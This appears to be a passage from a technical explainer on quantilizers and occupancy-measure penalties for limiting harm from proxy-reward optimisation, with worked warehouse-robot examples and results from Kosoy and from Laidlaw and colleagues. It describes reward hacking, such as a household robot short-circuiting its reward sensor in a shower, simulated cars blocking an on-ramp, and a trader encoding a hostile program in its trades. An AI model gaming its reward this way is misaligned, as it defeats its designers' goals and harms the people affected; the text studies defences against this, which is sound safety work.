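Let x(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, and x₀(s) the share the base policy spends there. These are the occupancy measures from the previous section, summed over steps and actions. If each step in state s costs c(s), the agent's expected cost per step is the sum of x(s)c(s) over all states.

Suppose the designers want this to be at most 1/q times the base policy's expected cost for every non-negative c. That is equivalent to requiring

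x(s) ≤ x₀(s)/q for every state s.

The proof is the same as for a single choice, with states in place of options and shares of time in place of probabilities.

Protecting against unknown additive harm therefore means solving a constrained Markov decision process with one constraint per state. The designers don't need to know which states are harmful, because they limit the time spent in each state. If the harm also depends on the action, they can make the latest action part of the state.

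Limiting each action separately isn't enough. Suppose a warehouse robot can be at its dock, in the aisles or in a cold store, where it earns 0, 1 and 10 per step respectively. At the dock it can wait or enter the aisles. From the aisles it can return to the dock or go on to the cold store, and from the cold store it always returns to the dock. Under the base policy, the robot enters the aisles on 20% of its steps at the dock and goes on to the cold store on 25% of its steps in the aisles. In the long run the robot spends 80% of its time at the dock, 16% in the aisles and 4% in the cold store, and earns an average of 0.56 per step.

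A robot that quantilizes each action at q = 0.2 always moves forward, with a likelihood ratio of 5 at the dock and 4 in the aisles. It splits its time equally between the dock, the aisles and the cold store, so it is in the cold store 8.3 times as often as the base policy. Any harm there rises by the same factor, even though no single action has a likelihood ratio above 5. In the 100-step task, the step-by-step quantilizer kept its factor for additive harms only because no choice affected later ones.

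With a factor of 5 on each state, the robot may spend at most 20% of its time in the cold store and 80% in the aisles. Under the best policy, the robot always leaves the dock, then tosses a fair coin in the aisles to decide whether to go on to the cold store. It spends 40% of its time at the dock, 40% in the aisles and 20% in the cold store, and earns 2.4 per step. The coin toss is necessary because a robot that always goes on to the cold store breaks the limit, and one that never does earns at most 0.5 per step, less than the base policy.

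### A game against an adversary

In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) studies a version of this problem that replaces the fixed factor with a penalty. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary chooses a non-negative penalty for each state. The only other restriction is that the base policy's average penalty can't exceed 1. The agent's payoff is its expected reward minus η times its expected penalty, where the designers choose η. A policy with the highest worst-case payoff is called *quantilal*.

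The adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state where x(s)/x₀(s) is highest. If the robot tosses its coin as above, that state is the cold store. A penalty of 25 there costs the base policy 1 per step on average and the robot 5. The agent therefore maximizes

expected reward − η × the largest value of x(s)/x₀(s).

If the base policy never visits a state, the adversary can set any penalty there without raising the base policy's average penalty. The agent must therefore avoid that state completely.

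If the proxy overstates the true reward in some states, and η is the average overstatement under the base policy, then the agent's average overstatement is at most η times the largest ratio of its visit frequency to the base policy's. If the penalty on that ratio is set to η, the agent maximizes a lower bound on its true reward.

Suppose the average overstatement is 0.45 per step. The base policy's true reward is then at least 0.56 − 0.45 = 0.11. A robot that always moves forward has a proxy reward of 3.67, but its guaranteed true reward is only 3.67 − 0.45 × 8.33 = −0.08. The robot that tosses a coin is guaranteed 0.15. The best guarantee is 0.31, achieved by a robot that always leaves the dock but otherwise acts like the base policy. Its largest ratio is 2.8.

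A penalty can't replace every limit, as the courier example shows. If η is below 0.38, the optimal policy is to always move forward. If η is between 0.38 and 0.56, it is to copy the base policy except at the dock, and above 0.56 it is to copy the base policy everywhere. The coin toss is optimal only when η is exactly 0.38, where it ties with other policies.

### Computing the policy

The agent doesn't need to remember how it reached a state. We can replace any policy that uses memory with one that, in each state at each step, takes every action with the average probability the original gave it over all the histories leading there. Both policies visit every state equally often, so they have the same expected reward and additive costs. If the discount factor is constant, the agent doesn't need to track the step number either.

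Kosoy finds the policy with the linear program from the previous section, plus one inequality for each state the base policy visits. The program also sets the agent's time in all other states to zero. If the factor is fixed rather than penalized, the added inequalities are x(s) ≤ x₀(s)/q. Kosoy proved that an exact solution can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a small known environment, this kind of quantilizing is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

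Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, the solution can depend on where the task begins, because the starting point affects how often the base policy visits each state. This effect fades as the discount factor approaches 1. If the warehouse robot starts at the dock and the discount factor is 0.9, it should go on to the cold store 47% of the time, which earns 2.05 per step. At 0.99 it should go on 49.7% of the time, which earns 2.36. These values converge to the long-run answers of 50% and 2.4. The optimal value converges in the same way in any finite problem with a fixed base policy that ignores the step number.

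### The 100-step task with additive costs

In the 100-step task, we can treat the latest number as the state. The base policy visits all numbers equally often, so a factor of 1,000 allows the agent to draw every number from the top thousandth, as the unrepaired agent does. It would then gain 49.95. Over 10,000 steps, it would gain 4,995 with the same factor, while whole-run selection would gain 97. The factor for the 100-step task is 1,000 instead of 10³⁰⁰ only because the designers assume that costs are additive.

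### A million harmless trades

This assumption can go wrong in Taylor's trading example, in which another computer runs a million recorded trades as a program. If the state is just the latest trade, the base policy spends half its time buying and half selling. A factor of 2 then imposes no restriction, because even an agent that always buys does so only twice as often as the base policy.

Even a factor of 1 might not help. If half the bits in the hostile program are ones, a trader who spells it out in purchases and sales buys exactly half the time, and the trader's occupancy measure is identical to the base policy's. Because neither a purchase nor a sale is harmful alone, no limit on the time spent buying or selling can rule out the trader without also ruling out the base policy.

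If the state includes the file on the other computer, the cost becomes additive, and a factor of 1,000 protects against the hostile program just as well as whole-run selection does. The guarantee fails in the simpler model because the state leaves out this file, which records the trades. Designers who assume additive costs therefore need to ask what in the environment records the agent's actions, even if they can't say what harm the record might do.

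But including the file makes the problem impossible to compute, because the linear program needs a separate limit for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible complete files.

Designers can instead include part of the history in the state. If the state in the 100-step task consists of the last k numbers, the limits cover any harm caused by k numbers in a row, and any sum of such harms. The best agent chooses its numbers so that every block of k in a row is a random draw from the best thousandth of such blocks.

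| Numbers in the state | States, with numbers rounded to two decimals | Gain with a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 49.95 |
| 2 | 10,201 | 48.5 |
| 10 | about 10²⁰ | 29 |
| 100 | about 10²⁰⁰ | 9.7 |

The gains ignore the rounding. With two and ten numbers, they are slightly higher than the 48.4 and 24.9 of the agent that selects independently at each step, but that agent is also protected against combinations of numbers that aren't next to each other.

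When the state contains the whole history, the limits apply to complete runs, and the gain falls to that of whole-run selection. But this form of whole-run selection doesn't depend on what the trusted operators would have done in other circumstances. In the coin-toss example with Anna and Ben, the policy from the linear program with a factor of 10 draws from the best tenth of numbers after either result and averages 0.95, which matches the better of the two earlier answers. The method is hard to use in practice because there are so many possible histories.

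### Choosing a state at random

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* applied quantilizing to states in 2017, before quantilal control. The paper is about agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

The paper's simplest agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most m of the N states have a corrupted reward, and high rewards are common enough that at least (1 − δ)N states qualify. Even if every corrupted state qualifies and is worth nothing, the agent's average true reward is at least

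δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N). The agent's *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible average reward, is then at most

1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupted, the threshold is 0.968. At most 3.2% of the qualifying states are corrupted, and the regret is at most about 0.06. Under similar assumptions, the paper proves that regret can be close to 1 both for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and for an agent that tries to infer the true reward from the observed reward.

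The method needs no base policy, but it counts every state equally. If a designer's model divided the shower into 1,000 slightly different states, the number of corrupted states would rise by 999, and the bound would weaken. A quantilal policy avoids this problem because the limits on those 1,000 states depend on how often the base policy visits them.

Random actions don't give the same protection. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupted state. Agents that sometimes act at random, as reinforcement learning agents often do, spend nearly all their time in the corrupted state. An agent that chooses between the two states goes to the corrupted one only half the time.

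Most tasks don't allow an agent to collect high reward by staying in one place. Simply choosing at random among high-reward policies can fail if they all get their reward from the same corrupted state. The paper therefore assigns each candidate policy its own non-overlapping set of states and requires every state in the set to contribute enough to that policy's reward. The agent picks a policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. If the sets contain n states in total, the regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − m/n). The paper presents this version as purely theoretical, because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state.

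### Penalizing the average ratio

Limiting visits to every state is impractical in a large environment. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead penalizes the chi-squared divergence between the agent's occupancy measure, x, and the reference policy's, x₀. This divergence is the average of x/x₀ over the states the agent visits, minus 1. If the ratio never exceeds M, the divergence is at most M − 1. An agent with a small divergence can still have a large ratio in states it rarely visits.

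Their guarantee assumes that the proxy is a reasonable measure of the true reward under the base policy. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits, with r above zero. Then

true gain/σ ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain/σₚ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where σ and σₚ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error. The error has variance 1 − r² in standardized units, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the agent can increase its average.

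For the warehouse robot that tosses a coin, the proxy gain is 1.84, or 0.94 standard deviations, and the chi-squared divergence is 1.2. If the correlation is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.51 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the lower bound is slightly below zero, so the designers can't be sure that the robot does better than the base policy.

Unlike a quantilizer's cost bound, this bound can guarantee a real improvement, but the designers need to know the correlation with a reward they can't fully specify. The bound is also in standard deviations of the true reward, which rare disasters can make very large. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance per step of causing a loss of a million, the standard deviation is about 1,000. A guarantee that the true reward falls by at most 0.02 standard deviations then allows the expected loss per step to rise by 20 from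 the base policy's 1. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some problems a better policy exists but no policy makes the lower bound positive.

### Why similar actions can lead to different states

Laidlaw and colleagues show that a KL penalty on actions can miss large changes in the states the agent reaches. In one of their tests, an agent controls insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. An agent that consistently gives slightly less insulin than the base policy takes similar actions, but its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

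They also prove that, for a broad family of divergences, no penalty based on the average divergence between the agent's actions and the base policy's can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their proof essentially uses a situation that starts out good but can turn permanently bad. Suppose the base policy ends the good situation with probability 0.1% per step and the agent with probability 0.2%. The agent's divergence while the situation is good is only about 0.0004 nats per step. But with a discount factor of 0.999, the agent spends about a third of its discounted time in the good situation, compared with about half for the base policy.

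The divergence looks small partly because the theorem averages it over steps. Over the whole task it adds up to about 0.13 nats, all of which would count against an episode budget. An episode budget also limits the KL divergence between occupancy measures, because an agent can't change how often it visits each state without changing the distribution of its runs. The advantage of occupancy penalties is instead that they don't penalize changes in action that have no effect on which states the agent visits.

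### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach in five environments where maximizing the proxy leads to bad behaviour. In a traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, so self-driving cars learn to block a highway on-ramp and keep other cars waiting. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political downside of lockdowns. In the diabetes task, it weights the cost of insulin more heavily than the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The fifth task trains a language model against a small reward model and uses a larger one as the true reward.

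An agent can't calculate its occupancy measure directly in environments this large, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. The second network's output estimates the logarithm of x/x₀, and the agent loses reward where this estimate is high. The researchers alternate between training this network and training the agent.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher values are better.

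| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL between state occupancies | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
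| Chi-squared between state occupancies | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL between state–action occupancies | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared between state–action occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Occupancy penalties made the biggest difference in the diabetes task. Action penalties left patients slightly worse off than under the base policy, while the best occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, action penalties changed almost nothing, and the best occupancy penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

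In traffic control, the chi-squared penalty on states alone did much worse than either penalty on actions, and results with the KL penalty on states alone varied greatly between training runs. Applying the penalty to states and actions together avoided both problems. Chi-squared did better than KL in most comparisons, but KL had the higher median in the pandemic task when the penalty covered only states.

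For the language model, the researchers compared only penalties on actions, because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent when the model writes a single response. The chi-squared penalty led to slightly higher scores than the KL penalty, and its results varied less between training runs.

These comparisons favour every method because they give each one the penalty weight that produced its highest true reward, which designers couldn't measure. Occupancy and chi-squared penalties also worked over a wider range of weights, so a designer who has to guess is more likely to pick a good one. But the experiments don't test a cost guarantee. The second network learns from samples, so it can't reliably estimate how often the base policy visits a state that appears once in a million steps.

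### Later evidence

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the best-performing versions of these penalties with their own reward-repair method in the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and grid-world tasks. Their method, which corrects the proxy using comparisons between runs, did better in all four. They attribute this to reference policies that weren't good enough for a penalty on divergence to work well. However, their method had extra information, since simulated judges compared runs according to the true reward.

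*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a more basic problem in several grid worlds. In many cases, no penalty weight would rank the desired policy, which is trained on the true reward, above both a safe policy and a policy that exploits the proxy.

For example, suppose the desired policy earns 2 more proxy reward than the safe one and has an occupancy divergence of 1. The exploiting policy earns 10 more than the safe one and has a divergence of 3. The desired policy beats the safe one only if the penalty weight is below 2, but it beats the exploiting one only if the weight is above 4.

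A fixed limit on divergence doesn't solve this. With a limit of 1, the agent could follow the exploiting policy in a third of its runs and the safe policy in the rest. This mixture's divergence is at most 1, because mixing two policies never gives more than the weighted average of their divergences. The mixture earns 3.3 more than the safe policy, so the agent prefers it to the desired policy, although the limit still reduces how often the agent exploits the proxy.

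### Unknown and partly hidden environments

The linear program for a quantilal policy requires exact transition probabilities and a state the agent can observe. Researchers have considered extensions to unknown and partially observed environments since 2018, but the exact algorithm doesn't cover those environments.

Errors in the model can break the guarantee. Suppose the warehouse robot's model wrongly predicts that the way to the cold store will be blocked on half of its attempts, sending it back to the dock. Under this model, the best policy is to try every time, and the robot should spend 20% of its time in the cold store. The way is actually always open, so the robot spends a third of its time there, and its cost factor is 8.3 instead of 5. A limit on the likelihood ratio of whole runs avoids this problem because the environment's probabilities cancel.

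The records will also lack some of the states that a learned model has to cover. A quantilal policy must never enter a state that the base policy never visits. In a large environment, however, nearly every state is new when described in detail, so the designers have to group similar states. If a group contains both harmless and harmful states, the agent can satisfy the limit on the group while spending much more time in the harmful ones than the base policy does.

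Hidden states cause a similar problem because a limit on how often the agent makes each observation doesn't limit how often it enters each underlying state, as the trading example shows. A likelihood ratio bound on whole runs covers hidden states too, but allows only the smaller gains of whole-run selection.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalties on occupancies to give different results from penalties on actions once developers train language models over long conversations or with tools. That depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the complete transcript, including the tools' responses, only one history leads to each state, and the KL divergence between occupancies equals the discounted sum of the divergences between actions. The two penalties differ only if the state describes a situation that different histories can lead to, such as the contents of a file system or the balance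 of an account.
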